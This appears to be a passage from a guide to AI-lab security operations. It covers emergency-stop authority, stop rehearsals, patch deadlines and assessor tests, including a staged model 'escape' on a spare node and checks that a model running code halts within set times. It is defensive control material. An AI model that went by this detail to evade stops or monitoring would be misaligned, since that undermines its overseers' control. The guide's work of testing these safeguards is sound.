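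One person should be able to stop a job, and nobody should be penalized for a false alarm. Restarting the job should require both its owner and the security lead. Because an attacker could use the stop to disrupt training, stop orders need a physical security key and a log entry. If the stop service fails, refusing requests is sensible for jobs in which a model runs code, but doing the same for paying customers would turn every fault in that service into an outage.

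A longer pause need not leave all the hardware idle. When OpenAI restricted its Astra models in August, their GPU allocation fell by 59.2% in a week, but other work used about 85% of the freed capacity, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The example organisation could also give paused nodes to its other projects, provided that it paused as a precaution and the nodes are clean. Monitoring also uses computing continuously, an overhead that OpenAI puts at roughly 20% of the inference computing being monitored.

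The least disruptive time to rehearse an emergency stop is during planned maintenance, when the run has to be restarted anyway. Just after a checkpoint, the person on duty ends the run with the emergency procedure instead of the usual command, and a colleague measures how long GPU power takes to fall on all 56 nodes. At least one rehearsal a year should be unannounced, at night and without the usual expert, because a procedure that depends on one person fails when that person is unavailable.

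### Draft policy clauses and test

The platform team installs security fixes within the deadlines set for each group of machines. The main training run stops for maintenance at least every two weeks. A machine not patched by its deadline accepts no new code until it has the fix or a written exception.

> The person on duty may stop any job without further approval, and the platform team rehearses this every three months. Nobody resets or rebuilds a node under investigation until the security lead confirms that the evidence is safe.

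To test the first clause, an assessor picks five recent security notices and compares the date of each fix with the date it took effect on every affected machine. The assessor checks the running version rather than the installed one, because a node can keep running its old kernel for weeks after a new one is installed.

To test the second clause, the assessor starts a harmless program on an unused GPU outside the scheduler, and someone should respond within 15 minutes. The assessor then asks the person on duty to stop a test job in which a model runs code. The model should stop producing output within one minute, and the job's other programs should stop within five. While the stop service is switched off, any new request for model output from such a job should fail.

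Finally, the assessor stages an escape on the spare node, leaving a marker in main memory and keeping a copy of the job's credential. The organisation passes if the marker is in the saved evidence, the credential no longer works, and the team can name the last checkpoint it would trust and explain why.
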